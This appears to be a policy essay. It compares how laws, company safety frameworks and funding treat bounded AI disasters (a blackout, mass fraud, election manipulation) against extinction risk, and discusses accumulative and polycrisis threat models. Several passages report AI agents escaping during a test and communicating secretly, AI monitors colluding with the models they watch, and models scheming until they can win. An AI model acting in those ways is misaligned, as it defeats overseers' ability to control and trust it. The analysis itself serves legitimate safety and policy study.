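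The record for electricity and finance is similar:

- After the 2003 blackout in North America, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. It passed the law in 2005, and the standards took effect in 2007. Parts of the industry had asked for such a law since the 1990s.
- In February 2011 freezing weather caused rolling blackouts in Texas. Federal investigators recommended protecting power plants against cold, but the state did not require it until after the much deadlier storm of 2021.
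- Three weeks after the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the American government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.
- Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, then loosened it for mid-sized banks in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank was one of those that benefited, and it failed five years later.

None of these disasters led governments to prepare much better for a different and larger one. Covid-19 is the most discouraging case, because the link between an ordinary pandemic and a worse one is so plain. It killed at least seven million people, yet the members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they did so without the United States. If the banks stopped working for a week, governments would probably make rules about backup systems for banks. Limiting the development of superintelligence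 would be a much larger step, and few voters would see its connection to a banking failure.

Leaders' responses can also do harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors and for years burned more coal than it otherwise would have. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, far more than radiation from Fukushima did.

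An AI disaster could also be harder to recognise than Chernobyl was. Everybody could see that a reactor had exploded, but the cause of a power cut may stay unclear for months, as the intruders' route into the smaller Polish heating plant did. If a hostile state used AI to attack a grid, politicians would have good reason to blame that state, and others would blame the utility for its weak passwords. The public might never regard the attack as an AI disaster.

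Public opinion and policy may change without a disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues point to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both. They think it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. People have no comparable memory of an AI disaster, and a bounded catastrophe would give them one.

The leaders' response would then depend partly on which proposals were ready. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who calls such disasters "focusing events", compared how American politicians responded to several kinds. Earthquakes tended to advance policies for reducing future damage, because an organised group of scientists and engineers already had proposals. There was no such group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly debated relief money. After an AI disaster in 2027, leaders would probably enact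 whatever proposals were already in circulation, including some written to address a different danger.

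## Which harms the laws, company policies and research money cover

If worry about extinction crowds out other harms, the effect should be visible in laws and budgets, where legislators and funders had to choose. Three imaginary cases help to check them:

- **Blackout.** A cyberattack that uses AI cuts off power to five million people for five days. At the death rates researchers found in New York in 2003 and in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, it kills 150 to 275 people. Scaling the earlier cost estimates gives a loss of $1 billion to $6 billion.
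- **Fraud.** Criminals use AI to steal $2,000 each from a million people, or $2 billion in total.
- **Election.** AI personas posing as ordinary voters change the winner of a national election. Nobody dies or loses property.

### What three American states count as catastrophic

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a size for a catastrophic risk and lists the conduct that can cause one. The size is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable, and a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

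- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

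New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. New York's governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's term and its single-incident wording, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two.

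None of these definitions mentions extinction. Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of humanity affected, about 16 million times as many as 50 people. Yet concern about extreme risks helped to produce these laws, which also apply to far smaller disasters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three, and warns that AI misbehaviour could in extreme cases threaten humanity.

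The rules are fairly light. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat offenders in the other two states. None of the three laws lets a state block a model because it is dangerous.

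### How the cases fare under state law

The blackout is large enough to count because it kills more than 50 people. It might not meet the financial threshold, since much of the cost of a power cut is lost work and sales, which may not be "property". Relying on deaths is difficult in practice because researchers usually need months to estimate how many people a blackout killed, and a developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

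The law then covers the blackout if AI agents attacked the grid on their own, but probably not if a state hacking group directed the attack and used a model as an assistant. The law treats weapons differently, since helping a person build a biological weapon is enough for it to apply.

It is unclear whether the definition covers an attack in which a person chooses the target and then leaves an agent to work alone for 15 hours, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra took in AISI's hardest test. Choosing the target might count as meaningful oversight. As agents need less supervision, more attacks should fall within the definition.

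An early version of SB 53 would have covered all of these attacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before it became law.

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial loss | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
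| Losses that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Theft and extortion | Limited human intervention | No meaningful human oversight |

Legislators thus halved the number of victims required but narrowed almost everything else.

The change matters most for the fraud case. The list of conduct includes theft by false pretense, so legislators did have fraud in mind. But a million thefts of $2,000 look like a million incidents, each far below the threshold. California's attorney general could argue that one model running one campaign is a single incident, but legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct," which would have settled the question. For the fraud to count, the criminals would also have to let the model act almost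 entirely on its own.

A reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that if a law added up unrelated thefts, they would soon qualify as a "catastrophe" every year. Reported losses from AI-related fraud in the United States are already close to $1 billion a year. A law about catastrophes can sensibly leave such recurring losses to other laws. The rule is harder to defend when one group uses one model to run a whole fraud campaign.

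Larger financial shocks can also fall outside the definition. Its list of conduct does not include spreading a false rumour about a bank. California also excludes any fall in the value of shares, so the losses of a failed bank's shareholders would not count. In Nicholas Carlini's example, a bank loses $3 billion because borrowers fool its lending model. That case probably falls outside the definition too, because the borrowers commit the fraud, not the model.

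The election case is not covered at all, because it involves no injuries or lost property and persuading voters is not on the list. American legislators have little room to regulate such persuasion, because the constitution protects political speech, including much that is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds.

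SB 53's incident rules have a similar gap for near misses. A loss of control is grounds for mandatory reporting only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face, unless the agents' secret communication counted as deceiving their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

### The European approach

*Article 3* of the European Union (EU) AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the European market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. *Recital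 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples that include disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes and economic security.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns this into a procedure for companies. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Every company that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
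- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, with economic security and democratic processes among the examples.

The code easily covers the blackout case, even if people direct the attack, because it applies when AI makes attacks easier for malicious actors. It also easily covers the election case, since it mentions that manipulation could undermine democratic processes. Whether it covers the fraud case is less clear. Criminals who deceive a million people distort the behaviour of a large population, and the code refers to both deception and personalised targeting. But $2 billion is about 0.01% of the EU's yearly output, which may be too little to count as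 a significant effect on its market.

European law can still miss harms caused with weak models. The British persuasion experiments showed that even a small open model can be persuasive. If personas running on such a model swung an election, a company could argue that the risk was not specific to the most advanced AI. The American laws have the same gap, because a model that small would fall far below their threshold of 10^26 operations.

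The EU's reporting rules have a much lower threshold. A single death makes an incident serious, compared with 50 deaths or injuries for a catastrophe in California. Disruption to infrastructure also makes an incident serious, but only if it is "serious and irreversible". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns AI systems in high-risk uses, gives examples of irreversible disruption, including damage to a power substation that would take years to replace, damage to specialised equipment that is not readily available, and the corruption of financial records that nobody can reliably restore.

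A five-day blackout that left the equipment intact would therefore not qualify as an infrastructure incident, though the AI provider would still have to report it within ten days because of the deaths. If the attack destroyed large transformers, the blackout would qualify, and the provider would have two days to report it. Engineers would also distinguish the two cases by whether the equipment survived.

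The European rules also cover blackouts caused by an AI system's mistakes, because AI that helps operate an electricity grid can be classed as high-risk. SB 53's definition leaves such mistakes out, since they are not cyberattacks or crimes and don't necessarily involve a model evading anyone's control.

### Companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangers that the company measures before releasing a model. The first version, published in December 2023, covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. A revision in April 2025 dropped persuasion and kept three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

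OpenAI's revised framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. All three cases are far below that threshold. To reach it, the blackout would have to kill several times as many people or cost at least 15 times as much. OpenAI would still measure the skills that make the attack possible, because a model that can break into hardened networks could also do much more damage. A framework written for huge disasters can therefore also protect people from smaller ones that depend on the same skills.

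Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered cyberattacks. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm "at severe scale". Manipulating a national election could plausibly qualify, but the framework gives no figure for what counts as severe.

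Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. In October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy described the risk as too poorly understood to include in the company's commitments. A rewritten version from February 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

In his essay, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The American government could block a model that failed, but Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protection against political favouritism. The risk of favouritism is a good reason to leave persuasion out, because a government could use a power to ban overly persuasive models against models whose answers it disliked.

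The table shows how the three cases fare under each set of rules.

| Rules | Blackout | Many small frauds | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes if the AI acts alone or escapes control, probably not if people direct it | Probably not, because each theft is a separate incident | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Possibly, as manipulation or a threat to economic security | Yes, if the risk comes from an advanced model |
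| OpenAI, April 2025 | The hacking skills, though the loss is below the threshold | No, only usage rules | No, only usage rules |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly, as sabotage by an AI system | No, only usage rules | No, only usage rules |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, if the harm is severe | Unclear | Yes, if the harm is severe |
| Amodei's proposed federal testing | Yes | No | No |

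Differences between the companies matter less than they seem to, because several have signed the same European code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others as signatories. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework but within months signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

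A company can still act against a harm that its safety framework leaves out. OpenAI shut down the Iranian false-news operation before the 2026 midterms, although persuasion was no longer one of its tracked risks. But a tracked risk can delay a model's release, whereas usage rules apply only once people are using the model.

### Other laws passed at the same time

Legislators have also passed AI laws that address concerns other than catastrophes. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same season as SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The Illinois bill was one of a package of eight, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes New York's law as unusual because most state AI laws and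 bills deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

A count of laws does not measure how much effort went into each, and nobody knows what legislators would have passed if extinction had never come up. Still, if extinction risk had drawn legislators' attention away from other harms, laws about it should not be rare.

The gaps may instead exist because one group of laws covers everyday harms to individuals and another covers dangerous abilities of the most advanced models. A large fraud campaign or a subverted election can be poorly covered by both, because it is too big for consumer law to handle well and involves neither weapons nor an AI acting alone.

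### What governments discussed at their summits

Extinction risk also does not appear to have steadily dominated international summits. It was prominent at the first one, in Britain in 2023. The next, in Seoul in May 2024, gave innovation and inclusion the same priority as safety, although 16 companies promised there to publish frameworks for severe risks.

Brookings observes that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. The French organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Brookings welcomed the change, partly because it considered artificial general intelligence a remote prospect and saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research. Events in 2026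 have made that reason out of date.

India continued in the same direction when it hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's motto was "people, planet and progress", and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and China, which had rarely agreed on such a text. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth.

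These summits offer a rough test of whether discussing extinction takes time away from blackouts, fraud and election interference. If it did, those subjects should have gained time when extinction got less. In Paris and New Delhi, the time went mostly to investment, jobs and development instead. Governments that lost interest in extinction appear to have lost interest in other disasters too. Interest in safety revived only with the alarm of September 2026.

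### Following the money

Nobody publishes a complete breakdown of AI safety funding by type of risk, and companies do not disclose their internal spending by risk. Individual programmes do show some funders' preferences. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. Most of these areas dealt with models that deceive their developers or escape their control, and none dealt with fraud or elections.

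The British government has funded both kinds of work. In July 2025, AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. That was less than twice the £8.5 million it had announced a year earlier for "systemic safety", or ways to protect society from problems such as deepfakes and AI failures in essential services.

The organisations that would suffer the damage work with much larger sums. The table lists some American examples beside the AI programmes.

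| Who pays | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety research | $40 million, offered in 2025 |
| AISI | Alignment research | £15 million at launch in 2025 |
| AISI | Systemic safety | £8.5 million, announced in 2024 |
| Bank of America | Its own cybersecurity | More than $1 billion a year, as of 2021 |
| US Congress | Stronger and more flexible grids | $10.5 billion over five years, from 2021 |
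| US Congress | Cybersecurity at small and rural utilities | $250 million over five years, from 2021 |
| US Congress | Election security grants to states | $425 million in 2020, $55 million in 2024, $15 million in 2025 |

At its 2021 rate, Bank of America alone spends $40 million on cybersecurity in about two weeks. Moving all of Open Philanthropy's programme money to bank security would barely change what banks spend, but it would remove a large part of the outside funding for alignment research. The comparison is loose, because a bank's budget also pays for protection against ordinary hackers, and the Trump administration later cancelled some of the grid grants. But the difference is so large that AI safety funders can hardly have left the banks or the grid short of money.

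### Whether a missing harm is a neglected one

A harm is neglected if more money or effort would prevent a lot of it and nobody else is likely to provide that money or effort. Total spending is a poor guide to neglect, since billions of dollars can go to work that does little to prevent the harm.

Blackouts receive considerable regulatory attention, even where AI law would not cover them. The compulsory reliability standards for American power companies include cybersecurity rules. The law behind these standards allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation in total. In 2019 regulators fined one utility $10 million for 127 security violations.

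The electricity rules cover the high-voltage grid but leave local distribution mostly to the states. The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and on Polish wind and solar farms in 2025 both involved distribution networks. Additional spending would probably achieve more at a small utility that still uses default passwords than at a large one that regulators already inspect.

Legal protection against fraud losses varies by country. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The rule is not specific to AI, but it gives banks a strong reason to stop AI-driven fraud. American victims who authorise a payment themselves usually have no such right. If criminals tricked a million households into sending $2,000 each, every loss would be well within the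 British limit, so banks would bear most of the $2 billion total in Britain, while households would bear most of it in the United States.

Election interference by persuasion is the most neglected of the three harms in the United States. State AI laws don't cover it, and federal grants for election security, which went mostly to voting equipment and computer systems, have shrunk. In early 2025 the federal government stopped funding a centre that shared warnings among election offices, and the FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence. Critics of these bodies had accused the government of censoring Americans' opinions. That dispute explains the cuts much better than a focus on extinction does.

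The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and those that fail to comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. After Romania annulled its election in December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok under that law.

Some work also gets neglected because two well-funded groups can each reasonably regard it as the other's job. For example, there is no public test of whether a model could destroy grid equipment. AI companies have the unreleased models but no substations, while utilities have substations but usually cannot examine the models. Similarly, with fraud, an AI company can see the messages its model writes and a bank can see the payments, but neither sees both. Running such tests and sharing data would cost little compared with either side's existing budget.

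## Whether work on one kind of risk helps with the other

People who deny that we must choose between preventing bounded catastrophes and preventing extinction usually defend three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that smaller disasters could build up into an existential catastrophe. The second is that many measures protect against both kinds of risk. The third is that where a measure protects against only one, a funder can pay for some work on each.

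### How smaller disasters could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative hypothesis" of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On this hypothesis, AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the usual picture, in which a superintelligence acts suddenly and humanity loses everything at once.

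Kasirzadeh treats the world as a system of connected parts, such as the economy, politics and the military, and her argument relies on three features of that system:

- Local damage compounds. Small harms spread and combine, often after a delay, and threaten the whole system once they pass a threshold.
- Only some critical systems have to depend on AI. A superintelligence taking over the world would need access to nearly all of them.
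- Damage feeds back in several directions. Economic trouble changes politics, for example, which then changes the economy again.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2035. Deepfakes, surveillance and deceptive financial products have already weakened trust and markets when a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

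Kasirzadeh's scenario combines a blackout, a financial shock and political manipulation. She describes worldwide dysfunction and calls irreversible collapse a real possibility, but doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. She wants researchers to test the hypothesis with computer simulations. She sees "no inherent reason" to think such a collapse less likely than a sudden takeover, but concluding that the two are equally likely would require a tested model.

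### The polycrisis argument

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument and states its premises separately. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover story, so the danger must come from another source.

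The first premise is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost jobs and concentrated wealth and power, though the premise requires only some of them to happen. Few people would dispute it, since several have happened already. But the harms so far have been small relative to a whole society. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack, the 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million, less than 0.1% of a year's health spending in England.

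According to the second premise, the harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest, which could happen in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, much as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
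- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to use their power to stop them.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales concedes in a footnote that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales leaves such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly. That is a fair way to study a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

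The third premise is that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three ways this could happen. A few people, companies or states might become too powerful for anyone to remove. People might keep handing decisions to AI, because anyone who refused would fall behind, until they could no longer take back control. Or an AI might seize power because society had become too weak to stop it.

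If the premises have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 2%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9%. Raising the first probability to 100% increases the result only to 1%, while lowering the third to 0.02% reduces it to 0.009%. Bales claims only that the polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, which leaves the third probability open.

Two of the three routes could leave most people alive but permanently powerless. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about election interference, which could help entrench a regime, than about blackouts or fraud.

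### A fictional cascade and a real week of outages

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical scenario in which failures spread between industries in July 2028. A minor bug disables a company that manages internet traffic. Its customers' AI agents automatically start up servers at other cloud companies, whose agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut out new customers. Businesses then turn on servers in their own buildings. Electricity demand jumps, and AI agents at the power companies impose rolling blackouts.

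Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, trapping ambulances in traffic. Small investors' trading agents try to profit from the confusion, and the authorities have to close every market. Hundreds of people die and shares lose trillions of dollars in value, although each agent has done what its owner wanted.

Some of the links are doubtful. For example, moving computing work from a data centre to an office mostly shifts electricity demand rather than increasing it, so a power company might not need to cut anyone off. The article admits that experts could quibble with the details. It is more convincing on its general point that testing each agent alone can't show how thousands of different agents will react to one another. It suggests that developers test different models together and publish the results.

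In November 2026, a real series of outages made many people fear something similar. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven that happened within a week.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office software | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
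| 13 November | The US air traffic authority's network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | A system outage |
| 16 November | Some transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
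| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Maintenance, during which patched systems failed to restart |

Nobody has found a common cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

A bad week of outages is weak evidence of a cascade, because a cluster like this can happen by chance. If 500 well-known organisations each had an outage worth reporting every two years on average, there would be about five a week. By chance alone, roughly one week in five would have seven or more. The rate is a guess, though, and the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years was plainly not an ordinary event.

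AI was indirectly connected to at least one of the outages. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence blamed that patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Similarly, one discovery could lead many organisations to make risky changes in the same week, so several could fail at about the same time even if no failure triggers another.

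### Why societies usually recover

One objection to accumulative risk is that societies have nearly always recovered from disasters. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that a typical Japanese city bombed in the Second World War regained its relative size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its earlier growth trend by about 1975. But recovery can take much longer. After the palace societies of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks had no writing for about four centuries.

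Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's, and points to how fast Covid-19 spread from one region to the world's economies and supply chains. But Covid-19 doesn't show that the damage from such a shock lasts, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021. Connections also let countries help each other, as when France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid.

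Her reply is more convincing about places that never recovered. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, while people elsewhere survived. If a collapse reached every country at once, no unaffected region could send help or resettle the ruins.

A simple calculation shows when crises accumulate. Let d be the damage from each crisis, and k the share of existing damage that people have not repaired when the next one comes. If crises keep coming at the same rate, the damage just after each one approaches:

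d / (1 − k)

If each crisis uses up 10% of society's capacity to cope, and people repair half of the accumulated damage each year, then with one crisis a year the total loss levels off at 20%. With a crisis every three months and the same pace of repair, it levels off at 63%. With one crisis a year but only a tenth of the damage repaired each year, it approaches 100%, which would leave society with no capacity to cope.

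Crises therefore accumulate only if they are very frequent or repair is very slow. All four of Bales's mechanisms concern slow repair, so researchers could look for early signs of it, such as each new blackout or bank failure taking longer to fix than the last one of similar size. The November outages showed no such sign, since most services returned within hours or days.

### Measures that protect against both

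A measure that makes both blackouts and extinction less likely would be worth more than one that prevents only blackouts, even if blackouts could never add up to extinction. How much more depends on how well the shared measure would work against a hostile superintelligence, which would look for ways around it.

| Measure | Against bounded catastrophes | Against a hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
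| Testing before release | Helps, especially with hacking and weapons skills | Weak if the system recognises the test or escapes before release |
| Incident reporting | Helps people avoid repeating a failure | Helps only if there are warning signs |
| Secure software | Strong against known kinds of attack | Slows the system down, with no guarantee of stopping it |
| Spare equipment and backups | Strong | Weak if the attack continues |
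| Running services without AI | Strong | Makes it possible to switch the system off |
| Deposit insurance and election reruns | Strong in the right cases | Almost none |

Testing a model's hacking skills before release gives warning both of criminal use and of the model acting on its own. But *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that such tests predict actual risk poorly, because harm also depends on how widely people use a model, what they connect it to and how society responds. It proposes also assessing how vulnerable and resilient each country is. For example, a model that writes convincing scams will do more damage where bank payments are instant and nobody reimburses victims.

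Testing before release may come too late for a hostile system, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) wants developers to monitor models throughout training, so that they can catch a model that starts to scheme before it gets good at hiding its scheming. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, thinks the failures of current models are mostly "bounded", meaning that the models misunderstand a task or cheat at it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. As long as this is true, developers can use one AI to monitor another. Adding more monitors would be useless if they colluded with the models they monitored.

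Incident reporting helped make aviation safer because investigators studied each crash and made sure that other airlines learned from it. The same approach works for blackouts and fraud, because people survive the first failure and can prevent the next. It would not work for a successful AI takeover, because nobody would be able to act on the findings.

Near misses can still give warning, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has run n times without a serious incident, a common statistical rule says with 95% confidence that the chance of an incident on any given run is below about 3/n. A million clean runs would imply a chance below about 1 in 330,000. But the rule assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which would be false for a system that behaved well only until it had a chance of winning.

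**Secure software.** Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it could make fixing bugs and round-the-clock security cheap. Companies have tended to put new features ahead of fixing bugs, and small organisations can't afford security staff at all hours. Justin Cappos, a security researcher quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, says AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. This is compatible with Barak's view, because Barak also thinks attackers may adopt AI sooner.

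A hostile superintelligence might get around even very secure software. Barak points out that a much more intelligent player can have moves its opponent doesn't know exist. The superintelligence could also persuade an employee to let it in. But secure software would make it harder to steal a model, and harder for a system only slightly cleverer than its guards to escape. Such a system will probably exist before a vastly superior one does.

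In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning the models or on keeping them from dangerous people. In November they announced a research organisation for work on resilience and related topics. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which two of them wrote earlier for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species.

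Resilience works well against bounded catastrophes because it helps whatever the cause. A spare transformer, for example, is useful whether a hacker or a storm destroyed the old one. But most resilience measures depend on the damage stopping and on somebody being free to repair it, and a hostile superintelligence could attack the spare transformer too.

Being able to run essential services without AI helps with both kinds of risk. People can switch off a dangerous system only if they can manage without it, and doing without AI may be getting harder. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming part of the core of America's critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. Staff who can operate substations by hand are already a good defence against cyberattacks, and they would also keep the power on if the government had to shut down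 an AI model.

Defences against biological weapons may also help with both dangers. Barak recommends early detection of viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The first three would also help in a natural pandemic. Screening could stop a terrorist from obtaining materials for a weapon, and would obstruct an AI that had to order them from a laboratory.

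### One field or two

If so many measures help with both kinds of risk, it may seem wasteful for separate groups of researchers to study them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to human extinction. According to the paper, many researchers accept this definition when asked, but in practice treat AI safety as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause.

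Some researchers argue that small and catastrophic harms often have the same origin. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Some catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI could undermine elections until people permanently lose political power. Researchers can also test their ideas on existing systems, while work on future systems relies on the further assumption that the results will carry over.

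Risks with the same cause can still need different solutions. Removing dangerous text from the training data might reduce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions in a model's output, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a capable model from resisting shutdown.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out in a broader field. They say it would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. They suspect it would not be more effective.

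Funders may struggle to judge which work reduces the most harm, because nobody can measure a small fall in extinction risk. A funder who wanted proof of results would favour a filter that blocks fraudulent messages, even if work on reducing extinction risk were far more valuable.

Their practical proposals don't depend on that assumption. They want researchers to publish at the same conferences, AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to accept projects that don't mention catastrophe. They also want political discussions of AI safety to include both kinds of expert. A combined team could catch problems that neither team would notice alone, though a company could also use a merger to hide cuts to one of them.

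### Where the aims conflict

Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. Barak places them on an axis from control to distribution. Control means restricting the best models, and knowledge of how to build them, to governments and other trusted groups. Distribution means giving many people access to good models and making it easier to see how governments and AI companies use theirs.

A pause in training new models could give researchers time to learn how to control them. Barak considers this the best argument for a pause. It would do less about fraud, because criminals can already write convincing messages with existing models. Utilities would have more time to fix their equipment, but they might not use that time. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 and slowly to climate change, and he fears that AI may be more like climate change. A pause could also protect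 today's leading companies from competitors. Inspectors might struggle to verify it, because a developer can disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

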